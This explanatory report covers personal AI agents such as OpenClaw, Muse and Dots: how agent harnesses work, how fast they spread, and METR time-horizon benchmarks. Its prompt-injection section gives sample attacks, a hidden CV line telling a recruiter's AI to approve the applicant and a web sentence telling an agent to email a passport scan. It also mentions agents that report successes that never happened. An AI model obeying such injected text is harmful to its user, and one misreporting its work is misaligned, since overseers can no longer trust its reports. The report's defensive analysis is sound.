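# How fast AI agents are improving and reaching the public, and whether safety practice keeps up

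## What a personal agent is, and what has to be measured

A personal agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for one person through that person's apps, accounts and files. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text. One example of a personal agent is OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own machines. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes two commercial ones, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, which run in the cloud. Such agents sort email, book travel and prepare invoices, sometimes before anyone asks.

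Personal agents have improved and spread quickly, and people disagree about whether testing and safeguards have kept up. This is partly because they disagree about the facts, and partly because "kept up" can mean several things, one of which can improve while another doesn't.

### From answering to acting

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's evening flight. A chatbot can explain her rights and draft a complaint, but she has to do the rest herself, so she has some chance of noticing wrong advice before it harms her. An agent with the same model can open the airline's site and change the booking.

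A loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is a program the model can call, such as a mail search or a payment form. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops, as de Macedo (2026) points out in *What makes a harness a harness*. The distinction is somewhat blurry in practice, since many chatbots already use a tool in a loop when they search the web before answering. For judging risk, the main question is whether the program can change anything outside the conversation.

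Pirch and colleagues trace a request for a weather spreadsheet through an agent's software. A request about a cancelled flight would follow the same steps. Suppose the traveller writes, "Get me home before noon tomorrow." The agent harness (the software around the model) receives the message and checks that she is authorised to instruct the agent. It then assembles a long text for the model, containing the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, whatever the agent has stored about her (such as her home airport and preference for an aisle seat), and finally her message.

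The model can only produce text, so to search her mail for the booking reference, it writes a line in a fixed format that specifies the tool and what to do with it. The harness detects the format, runs the search, adds the result to the end of the text and sends it all back to the model. The text now includes the airline's cancellation notice, so the model requests the rebooking page, which lists two flights, one free and one with a surcharge. The model and harness then repeat the process to check her calendar.

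The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete, the harness reaches its maximum number of steps, or the agent needs something from its user. It usually asks when a payment is involved. The hypothetical travel assistant in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which offers design advice for developers, asks for confirmation before any reservation or deposit. Riley describes an early tester of Dots who had forgotten to bill a publication. His agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. Our traveller gets a message proposing the free flight. When she says yes, the loop starts again.

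The model works from the whole accumulated text in every round, so a misread date in the second step can still affect the sixth. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body, lists such compounding errors among the ways an agent can act outside its intended scope without an attacker being involved. The model also generates the closing message, which can be false. De Macedo describes agents that hit an obstacle and report a success that never happened. A well-designed harness would use ordinary code to fetch the booking again and compare it with the model's report.

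### The parts, and which of them can change without a new model

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula Agent = Model + Harness. In this broad sense the harness includes the tools, memory, skills and permissions, though it helps to list them separately.

| Part | What it does for the cancelled flight | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces each next step as text | The developer trains a new one, or the harness switches to another existing one |
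| Harness | Runs the loop, assembles the text, carries out tool calls | A software update |
| Tools | Search mail, open the airline's site, pay | Someone connects or removes one |
| Memory | Supplies her home airport and preferred seat | The agent writes to it during ordinary use |
| Skills | Explain how this airline handles rebooking | The user, or the agent itself, installs one |
| Permissions | Allow reading mail, require a yes before paying | Someone changes a setting |

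Only changes to the first row have to wait for a new model release. Part of De Macedo's definition of a harness is that it requires neither retraining nor any particular model. In *Harness^2* (2026), the standing instructions, hard rules, memory, skills and guidance on tools are all files, so editing a paragraph can change the agent's behaviour. According to Pirch and colleagues, OpenClaw and related agents can also modify their own code. An agent that passed a safety test last week may therefore have new memories this week, a new payment tool, and a skill written by a programmer unknown to the agent's developer.

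A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that is added to an agent for a particular task. The model selects which tools to call when it uses the skill, so the same skill can lead to different actions with a different model or different surrounding text. Pirch and colleagues call it a common misconception that a skill is a small program that does the same thing every time. Someone who reads a skill's instructions before installing it therefore learns only part of what the agent will do with it.

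Permissions come in a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is a sentence in the instructions, such as "never pay without asking". The model usually complies, but later text can override the sentence. The sentence can also be lost when the accumulated text grows too long and the harness condenses it. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how condensing can drop a restriction the user set. The strong form is a check in ordinary code that refuses the payment until the user taps a button, whatever the model produces. Riley reports one limit on Dots that sounds like the strong form. When the agent looks for ways to help without having been given a task, its connections to the owner's apps are read-only.

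### Prompt injection, and why three harmless-looking features are risky together

The agent in the example reads an email and a web page that other people wrote. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent treats them as its user's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the applicant for interview. The traveller's assistant might read a page of alternative flights containing an invisible sentence that asks it to email her passport scan to some address "for verification".

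It works because the model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that stream marks her request as a command and the web page as information. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, until programmers found a way to pass along a visitor's input in a form that the database will never execute. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent. Developers can train models to give priority to the user's instructions, or label outside text as outside text, but these measures only make attacks less likely to succeed.

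People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user deliberately tricks a model into producing something its developer forbids. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes the two in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The distinction matters a lot for personal agents. The victim of a prompt injection is the user, and a trick that makes a chatbot give her a strange answer can, as Ying and colleagues stress, make an agent delete files or send private data away.

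Willison's trifecta is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. If any one of them is missing, the theft fails, because there is no passport scan to steal, the malicious sentence never reaches the agent, or the agent can't send anything out. Meta's version widens the third item to include changing things as well as sending them. That seems right for this kind of agent, because an injected instruction to cancel the traveller's return ticket would leave her stranded without stealing any data.

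Meta's rule is that an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session unless a human supervises it. In the cancelled flight example, this leaves three options. The agent could read only material from senders it has reason to trust, which rules out most of the web. It could work without the user's private data, which would reduce it to a flight search engine. Or it could read everything and ask before it acts. Most people would pick the last option, which depends heavily on the person approving the actions. Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning blindly, and Pirch and colleagues expect approval fatigue, the habit of clicking yes after many requests.

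David C repeats a stricter principle from an online discussion, that a model processing material from some party should have its privileges reduced to that party's. An agent that had just read a stranger's web page could then do only what the stranger could, so it probably couldn't rebook the flight. The risky combination is most of what makes a personal agent useful, so developers usually manage the danger rather than remove it.

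A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach or damage. Ying and colleagues fault OpenClaw for running directly on its owner's machine with the same disk access as the owner, which makes any successful trick more damaging. Pirch and colleagues compare two alternatives. IronClaw runs many of its tools in a closed environment that exposes only one working folder and a list of approved web addresses, while NemoClaw puts the entire agent in a sandbox. Pirch and colleagues warn that IronClaw's approach fails if a skill can find another route, such as an unrestricted command line.

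Even a perfect sandbox can't protect the traveller's mailbox from a hijacked agent, because she connected the mailbox on purpose. The sandbox can keep the agent away from the tax returns on her laptop, but even an agent running on its own computer in the cloud can still send email in her name.

### Four speeds

Arguments about whether safety is keeping up with AI agents tend to slide between four different quantities.

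The first thing to measure is growth in agents' capability, which is how hard a task they can complete. A common measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take.

Release frequency depends on what counts as a release. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Dots on an existing model less than a day after delaying a newer model over safety concerns. A count of new products would include that launch, but a count of new models would not. Updates to the harness and new skills may appear in neither count.

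Measures of growth in use usually track the number of users but not how much each one delegates to their agent. Someone whose agent summarises newsletters counts the same as someone whose agent pays the bills.

Safety practice is the testing, documentation, default settings, monitoring and repair that developers apply to an agent. There is no accepted number for how much it has improved. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a request for information on how to measure and improve the secure development of agents, which suggests that it did not regard the question as settled. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue hosted at MIT, describes safeguards in words that can't sensibly be added up into a score. Under one heading it notes training against prompt injection and that OpenAI launched the product with memory switched off,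 and under another it describes a virtual computer.

So the units are hours of human work, releases per month, people, and a list of descriptions. Converting everything to percentage growth doesn't make the measures comparable, because doubling a time horizon isn't equivalent to doubling a user base, and safety practice has nothing obvious to double. Twice as many tests may find the same flaws. Willison regards a filter that catches 95% of attacks as a failure by the standards of web security, where attackers can keep trying. If an improved filter catches 97.5%, that can be counted as a gain of 2.5 percentage points or as half as many misses, and it may be no gain at all once attackers adapt.

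"Outpacing" can still have a definite meaning if we compare two things at a time and choose a consequence that both affect. For example, the time between releases and the time testing takes can both be measured in days. If outside testers need six weeks to examine an agent and a new version comes out every four weeks, the testers will always be reporting on a version people have stopped using.

Expected harm combines use and safety in one measure, H = N × p × s, where N is the number of tasks people give to agents, p is the chance that a task ends in harm, and s is the average damage when it does. Suppose N grows tenfold while better safeguards cut p to a fifth and s stays the same. Each task is then five times safer, but total harm doubles, so it can be true both that agents are getting safer and that they are doing more damage. Greater capability affects all three terms. A better agent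 makes fewer mistakes, which lowers p, so people trust it with more and bigger tasks, which can raise N and s.

Capability outpaces safety practice in a different sense when agents can do something dangerous before anyone has a test for it, or when a safeguard worked only because older models were too weak to get around it. For example, a sandbox with an obscure flaw works only until a model can find the flaw.

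Safety practice would be keeping pace if developers repaired flaws faster than new ones appeared, if total harm stayed flat while use grew, or if tests found most serious problems before release and users found few afterwards. Rapid releases alone don't show that it is falling behind, since an update may repair a flaw. A higher incident count doesn't show this by itself either, since counts can rise because agents do more harm, because more people use agents, or because developers and journalists have started looking for incidents.

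## Release dates and user numbers

OpenClaw, Muse and Dots came out within about ten months of each other, but the idea behind them is older. Pirch and colleagues list Auto-GPT, an open-source program from 2023, among the first widely discussed agents. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used websites by clicking and typing. *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Can Complete Tasks For You* (2025) dates its successor, ChatGPT agent, to 17 July of that year.

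| Product | Release date | First large usage figure | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 24 November 2025 | 247,000 GitHub stars on 2 March 2026 | 98 |
| Muse | 8 September 2026 | Over 5 million US downloads, reported on 30 September | 22 |
| Dots | 29 September 2026 | None reported with the wider launch on 2 December | – |

The table compares downloads, which are installations, with stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. A star is a bookmark, so the table doesn't show that Muse spread four times as fast as OpenClaw.

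### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 he was calling it Clawdbot, a play on Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic complained about the trademark, so he changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January. Three days later he changed it to OpenClaw because Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue".

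The program became popular only around the time of these last two changes, about nine weeks after its release. That same week, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, which also went viral. Moltbook, the trademark dispute and the software itself were all in the news together, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed to the program's popularity.

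By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks, which are copies of the code that other programmers can change. It had averaged about 2,500 stars a day over its first 98 days, though most of them probably arrived in the five weeks after late January. Pirch and colleagues put the total above 360,000 stars in May, the sixth-highest on GitHub. Growth had slowed to at most about 2,000 stars a day after 2 March, even if the May count dates from the first of the month.

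Steinberger announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August, with quicker installation, a redesigned interface and cloud sessions that several people can share. Earlier in the year, a maintainer had warned that OpenClaw was too dangerous for anyone who couldn't run a command line. The new version made it easier for those people to install, but reviewers complained that its security hadn't improved to match.

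### Muse and Dots

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) is dated 8 September. The Associated Press report *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) puts the launch in August. An August launch would add at least eight days to every interval given here, but Meta's own date is the better one to use.

Muse started slowly. Three days after the launch, *Meta's Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch* (Sunil, 2026) described the response as subdued, although the app was already second in Apple's US App Store. By 30 September, the market research firm Sensor Tower was reporting more than 5 million US downloads. The 83,000 figure covers only iPhones and iPads, so we can't calculate an exact growth rate from the two figures, but most of the increase must have come after the first few days.

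Weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported internal Meta data showing that more than 3 million people gave the agent at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. On 21 October, 43 days after release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent. The headline of Osmonbekov (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, replaces "set up" with "used", which is a stronger claim than Zuckerberg made.

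OpenAI unveiled Dots at its developer conference on 29 September, as CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported. At first it was available only to customers on higher-priced plans, which *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) names as Pro and Business Premium. The same article lists a competitor, Anthropic's Claude Duet, which appeared as a research preview on 21 October. If that date is right, three of the largest AI companies launched always-on personal agents within about six weeks.

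On 2 December, 64 days after the unveiling, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month according to Bonifacic (2026) in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Dots also became available in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland that day, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. It is unclear how many people use Dots. ChatGPT has 50 million paying subscribers, according to i-scoop's *ChatGPT Work turns OpenAI's chatbot into an autonomous coworker*. That is a rough ceiling on the number who could switch Dots on through a paid plan, and the number who have done so could be far smaller.

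### What each number counts

Starring a project takes one click and doesn't require installing anything. People rarely remove a star when they lose interest, so a project's star total hardly ever falls. If half of OpenClaw's users had stopped using it in April, its star total in May would look much the same.

The star count can also leave out users. OpenClaw's licence lets other companies build on it, and the Chinese firms Tencent and Z.ai have announced services that do. People who use these services may never visit GitHub, so OpenClaw could have far more or far fewer users than stars. Forks take slightly more commitment than stars, but a programmer can make one and never run it.

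Downloads are a closer measure of use, since they at least show that someone installed the app. The public figures for Muse are Sensor Tower's estimates. Mendes (2026), in *Meta's Muse app tops 10 million US downloads in 40 days*, reports that only eleven other apps had reached 10 million US downloads that quickly since the firm began tracking in 2015. In the same period after their launches, ChatGPT had 3.7 million, Grok 500,000 and Claude 200,000.

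Muse's lead of nearly three to one over ChatGPT's phone app in U.S. downloads makes it look further ahead than it probably was. ChatGPT had been available on the web for months before the app came out, so many users didn't need to download it. The app also drew more of its early users from abroad. It had about 15 million downloads worldwide in 40 days, while EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) gives Muse 10.9 million worldwide.

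Download counts are even less useful for Dots, because it is inside the ChatGPT app. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) describes tapping a tab in an app she already had and finishing setup almost at once. She reports that OpenAI will turn Dots on by default for enterprise customers after a free trial that ends on 13 January. A count of people with access would then include employees who have never opened it.

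An account means that someone completed the setup, but they may never have returned. Weekly users are a better measure, but the count depends on the definition. Muse had 3 million under one definition and 4 million under another. Up to a quarter of the larger group gave the agent no prompt that week. Such people would hardly count as users of a chatbot, but a personal agent can work from a standing instruction, so some of them may have delegated more than people who typed a request every day. Others may have opened the app, looked around and left.

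Sensor Tower estimated that 30% of US Muse users returned seven days after installing the app, compared with an average of 19% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. After 14 days, the shares were 23% for Muse and an average of 16% for the other three. This is good retention for such a heavily advertised app, since advertising tends to bring in people who are merely curious.

Muse's lead was shrinking, though. Its 14-day retention was 77% of its seven-day retention, compared with 84% for the three chatbots. The comparison may also favour Muse, because the first people to install a new product are often the keenest. The app was six weeks old, so it had no three-month retention figure yet.

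Two estimates of Muse's daily users, from different sources, roughly agree. Zuckerberg said a quarter of the people who had adopted Muse used it daily, which would be about 2.5 million. Sensor Tower, an outside firm, estimated 2.5 million daily users on 16 October, up 15% in a week. The populations aren't identical, since Zuckerberg's figure covers only the United States and Canada, but the agreement makes it unlikely that the 10 million accounts were mostly unused.

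### Why use spread so quickly

Steinberger didn't have to train a model, because OpenClaw sends its text to an existing one, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models. This let a single programmer offer an agent with close to the best abilities on the market. But Auto-GPT also used existing models in 2023, so this can't be the whole explanation. Pirch and colleagues point out that models can now take in more text at once and are better at using tools, which lets agents work through longer tasks with little help. Better models probably made agents worth having, and other factors then determined how fast people got them.

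OpenClaw is convenient because users give it instructions in messaging apps they already have, including Signal, Telegram and Discord, so they don't have to learn a new program. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its launch notice, describes a similar arrangement for Dots, which people can reach by text message, Slack or Teams as well as in ChatGPT. Dots connects to more than 4,000 apps.

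OpenClaw also spread because anyone may copy, alter or sell it. Chinese developers adapted it to domestic models and messaging services, even as Beijing restricted its use in state offices. By May, Microsoft was testing a desktop version called ClawPilot internally. Outsiders also wrote add-ons, called skills, and Pirch and colleagues found marketplaces offering over a million of them. Many may have no users, but outsiders could make OpenClaw work with a new service without waiting for Steinberger to add it.

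Meta and OpenAI could rely on their existing audiences. Meta's apps, including Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, have 3.64 billion daily users, so 10 million accounts is about 0.3% of that audience. Ammon News' *Meta's Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026) attributes much of Muse's growth to promotion inside those apps, which had also helped Meta's social network Threads in 2023. Meta also paid for advertising. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse took up 23% of the company's advertising spending in September and 39% in October. Over those two months it rose from 73rd to 21st among US brands in how often people saw its advertisements.

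Muse is free for ordinary use. According to Osmonbekov, Meta plans to charge businesses when the agent helps them complete a sale, which gives Meta a reason to want people to delegate more of their shopping.

Dots spread more slowly, and the official reasons had little to do with demand. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users but released the agent in stages, and the first stage, on the Pro plan, lasted about two months. Ortiz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company started there because the agent needed a lot of computing power and because a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people used it. OpenAI credits efficiency improvements with making the wider release possible. European customers waited longer because regulatory approval took extra time.

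### How much people delegate

User counts don't show how much people delegate to their agents. For Muse, the best public evidence is what people spend through it. Zuckerberg said that shopping was its most common use, that the average purchase was over $200, and that Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise its credit limits in the first week. People were evidently letting the agent take part in transactions they cared about. But he didn't say how many purchases there were or how often buyers checked the order before it went through, and a few very expensive orders could have raised the average.

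Most of the detailed research covers other kinds of agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, studied people who used the agent in its Comet browser in December 2025. According to the summary in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), most use came from knowledge-intensive occupations, and use was higher in countries with higher income per head. These findings show much more about who delegates to agents than about how much they delegate. The same paper cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay for access to models. Programming accounted for 58% of the text that models processed there.

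*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) analyses Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. It calls the change "rapid but uneven" and finds that people also use Codex to draft documents, analyse data and coordinate communication. Part of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own employees, who have no usage limits and many colleagues to learn from. Their habits may show where other offices are heading, but they are a poor guide to what a typical customer does now.

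Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, is the most informative study on delegation. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's public interface for developers, and analysed about 500,000 sessions in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. The tool calls came from thousands of different customers, but the researchers couldn't tell which calls belonged to the same job. They could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but almost all of the work in those sessions was on software.

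People mostly delegated work to Claude Code in small pieces. The median turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users joined. Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed. Turn length is a rough measure of delegation, however, because a faster model can shorten turns even as people delegate more.

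Experience made a larger difference. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, since users have to pay some attention to interrupt. But people who distrust an agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions, which may explain part of the difference.

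Across the tool calls from other companies' software, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. These figures are only partly reassuring, because Claude itself did the classifying, often from a fragment of the job, and 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where approving every step becomes impractical if there are hundreds.

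In later data from Anthropic, covering about 400,000 sessions and 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. So an agent was already part of the ordinary working week for many programmers before Muse and Dots existed. It is unclear whether people who use agents to shop or sort their email will come to use them as much. Programmers can usually run the code to see whether it works and undo a bad change, but people can't test or undo an embarrassing email that their agent has already sent.

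The approval figures also became outdated quickly. When Anthropic collected them, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting, so the rise from 20% to 40% reflected users' own decisions. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, by default on most individual and team plans, an automated check would review actions, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. An October update extended this default to most Claude apps. Without having decided to, a user who never changes the settings now delegates far more than in January.

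## Benchmark trends and the forecasts built on them

How much people can usefully delegate to an agent depends on how hard a task it can finish. The best-known measure of this ability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, models couldn't reliably handle even remote executive assistance, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Muse and Dots now do roughly that job. METR thought agents struggled more with stringing many actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single step, which is a good reason to measure the length of the tasks they can complete.

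### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

METR first measures how long people take to complete tasks. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates, defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR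 has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for errors.

The people METR hires start each task with little background, and METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who already knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

METR then runs an agent six times on each of the same tasks. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent earned points without doing the task, and METR re-scores those runs.

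The next step is to fit a curve that predicts success from human time. METR uses a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which can be written without logarithms as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a human t minutes, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P(t) is one half for any k.

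Suppose an agent completes eight of ten half-hour tasks, five of ten two-hour tasks and two of ten eight-hour tasks. A curve with h = 120 and k = 1 fits these results exactly. It gives 1 / (1 + 30/120) = 0.8 for the half-hour tasks and 1 / (1 + 480/120) = 0.2 for the eight-hour tasks. The agent's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

Real agents can have a flatter curve than this. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. That corresponds to a k of about 0.8. The 80% horizon matters more to someone who wants an agent to pay bills, though 80% would still be a poor success rate for that. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

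A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent's reliability varies from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with that last group.

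To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the line rises from one hour to four hours over eight months, the horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is four months.

### How fast the horizon has grown

If the horizon doubles every d months, it doubles 12/d times a year and so grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) annually. This factor is sensitive to d, rising from about 3.3 at seven months to nearly 11 at 3.5 months.

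| Estimate published | Models in the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Updated plot, with longer tasks | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The doubling times of seven months and 131 days for AI time horizons differ mainly because they are measured from different starting years. People often quote them, along with 3.6 months, as if they were successive METR measurements of the same trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported new estimates from a larger set of tasks and found the same doubling time since 2019 as before, 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. The doubling time is 131 days only if the trend line starts in 2023. Progress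 did accelerate, but the acceleration was already visible in models released before 2026.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for an unchanged GPT-5 rose by 55% to 3 hours 34 minutes, which made the trend steeper. METR attributes the changed estimates mainly to the new tasks and random noise, with a smaller contribution from new testing software. The two trends also cover slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the new task set is better but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two trends measure slightly different things.

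METR's interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, which means growth of roughly 5 to 11 times a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is inside that interval. The November result is therefore compatible with progress having continued at the same speed since January. The November result is still informative because METR had added tasks far longer than those in the original set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth remained exponential for some abilities, though models were weaker on tasks that require judgement.

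One objection to the trend is that human time may not be a consistent measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that above 30 minutes difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

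This weakens any trend that starts in 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, because some of the later growth came from crossing the easy, flat region. But that can't explain the growth since early 2025, which was entirely above the flat region. In METR's January figures, the horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. It doubled about every 113 days over that period.

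The human times are uncertain too. METR's calculation leaves out failed human attempts and treats each task's length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis accounting for both. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change how fast the horizons double.

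An error in the estimated task lengths that grows with length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, it underestimated the length of the long tasks, and growth has been faster than its estimate.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for acceleration on four other measures. It found acceleration on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar speed-up on the fourth, WeirdML V2, but had too little early data to be confident. Many programming and mathematics tasks can be checked quickly and clearly, so developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It is also fairly easy to check whether a flight has been cancelled, but harder to judge whether a reply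 to an angry client is tactful. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are hard to check.

### Why the newest models are hard to measure

The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. The first four rows below come from METR's January release. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR.

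| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The two central estimates imply a doubling about every two months, or growth of about 50 times a year. But if the true value for Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of its interval, there was no growth. METR fits its line through many models because of this uncertainty.

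The uncertainty increases because models now pass most of the tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a set each take people 16 hours, and an agent completes eight of them. With k = 1, its horizon is 64 hours under the formula, well beyond any task it has attempted. One more success would raise the horizon to 144 hours, and one fewer would lower it to 37. A single task, perhaps one with a badly written description, can change the estimate by about a factor of two. The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. With the same eight successes and a k of 0.8, the horizon would be about 90 hours.

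METR's actual tasks are only slightly better suited to this. METR had timed humans on just five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other lengths were estimates. No task took more than 30 hours, according to a list of weaknesses METR (2026) published in March. For recent models, METR found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The curve it normally uses is highly sensitive to results on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on one-minute problems can affect the estimate for ten-hour ones.

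Cotra looked at the task results rather than the curve. METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. These results are better evidence of a strong model than the 12-hour figure, though they don't set an upper limit on what the model could do.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, called even the enlarged task set nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By then, readers could tell from public estimates that the best models had time horizons near or above two working days, but they couldn't rank those models.

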